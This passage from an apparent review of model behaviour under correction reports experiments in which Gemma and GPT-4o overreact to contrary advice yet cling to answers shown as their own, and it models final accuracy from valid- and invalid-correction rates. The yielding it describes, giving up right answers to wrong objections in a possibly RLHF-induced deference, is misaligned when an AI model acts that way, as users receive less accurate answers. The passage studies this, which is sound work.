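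Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. When the advice was blank, showing the first answer still raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although Gemma had received no new information.

The effect depended on the answer's stated source. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it about as often as when it was hidden. This is similar to the self-correction blind spot, where models correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error in their own reply.

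To measure how much weight Gemma gave to advice, they compared it with an ideal observer who updates by Bayes' rule. If p is the probability that the first answer is right and a is the stated accuracy of a model that disagrees, the new probability should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

With p at 0.80 and a at 0.70, this gives 0.63, a fall of 0.17. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. When the answer was visible, it fell 2.0 times as far as it should have, after subtracting the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

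| | Confidence in the first answer after the advice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.63 | Keep |
| First answer hidden | 0.37 | Switch |
| First answer visible | 0.67 | Keep |

In the last row, the model ends up close to the ideal answer only because the boost of 0.21 offsets most of its overreaction. The full results follow the same pattern. After opposing advice, Gemma was underconfident by 0.30 when its answer was hidden, but overconfident by only 0.09 when the answer was visible.

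Gemma's decisions also show the overreaction. An ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. When the adviser was 60% or 70% accurate, Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of 0.92 or 0.96, respectively. Above these levels, it quickly became much less likely to switch. As in the earlier grid experiment, confidence made Gemma more likely to keep its first answer, but only when that confidence was very high.

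This differs from the finding that confidence did not predict which models benefit from feedback. The difference may arise because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in the answer itself, while Jiang and colleagues averaged it over all the text in the first attempt.

GPT-4o showed both effects. OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to visible answers, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. They suggest that RLHF may cause the overreaction by teaching models to defer to others, but they did not test any models without RLHF. The advice came from another model, not a user, so sycophancy towards users may work differently.

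### Valid and invalid corrections

The ideal test described in the first section includes false corrections as well as true ones, so it has to measure two rates. Let V be the share of wrong answers that the model puts right after a valid correction, and I the share of right answers that it gives up after an invalid one. If its initial accuracy is A and a user challenges every answer, its final accuracy is

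A(1 − I) + (1 − A)V.

The table shows three imaginary models that all start at 80% accuracy.

| Model | V (%) | I (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10 | 5 | 78 |
| Compliant | 95 | 90 | 27 |
| Discerning | 80 | 10 | 88 |

A test with only valid corrections would rank the compliant model first, even though its final accuracy is the lowest, and a test with only invalid objections would rank the stubborn model first. Apart from any errors in the answers or feedback, InterruptBench, *Feedback Friction* and the split requests test only how models respond to valid corrections, so a high score could reflect either judgement or obedience. The same is true of the inserted updates that led some reasoning models to doubt the user.

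A single word like "rigid" describes these models poorly because they show two opposing effects. Seeing its own answer makes a model less likely to accept any correction, which lowers both V and I, while overreacting to disagreement raises both. Neither effect helps the model tell a valid correction from an invalid one, and a training stage that strengthened both effects could leave the average rate of changed answers about the same.

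None of the comparisons between training stages above gives both rates for the same checkpoints. They show that post-training often makes models yield more to objections they should reject, but it may also make them more willing to accept objections that are right. If V rose by as much as I, the model would have become more compliant, and if V rose by more, it would also have become better at telling right objections from wrong ones.

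Models can tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers are easy to check. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then showed it either its own answer or a wrong answer presented as its own. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its own answer in 8.8% of cases and the wrong one in 74.5%. It can't work out a city's latitude this way, so both biases probably do the most harm on questions the model can't check for itself.
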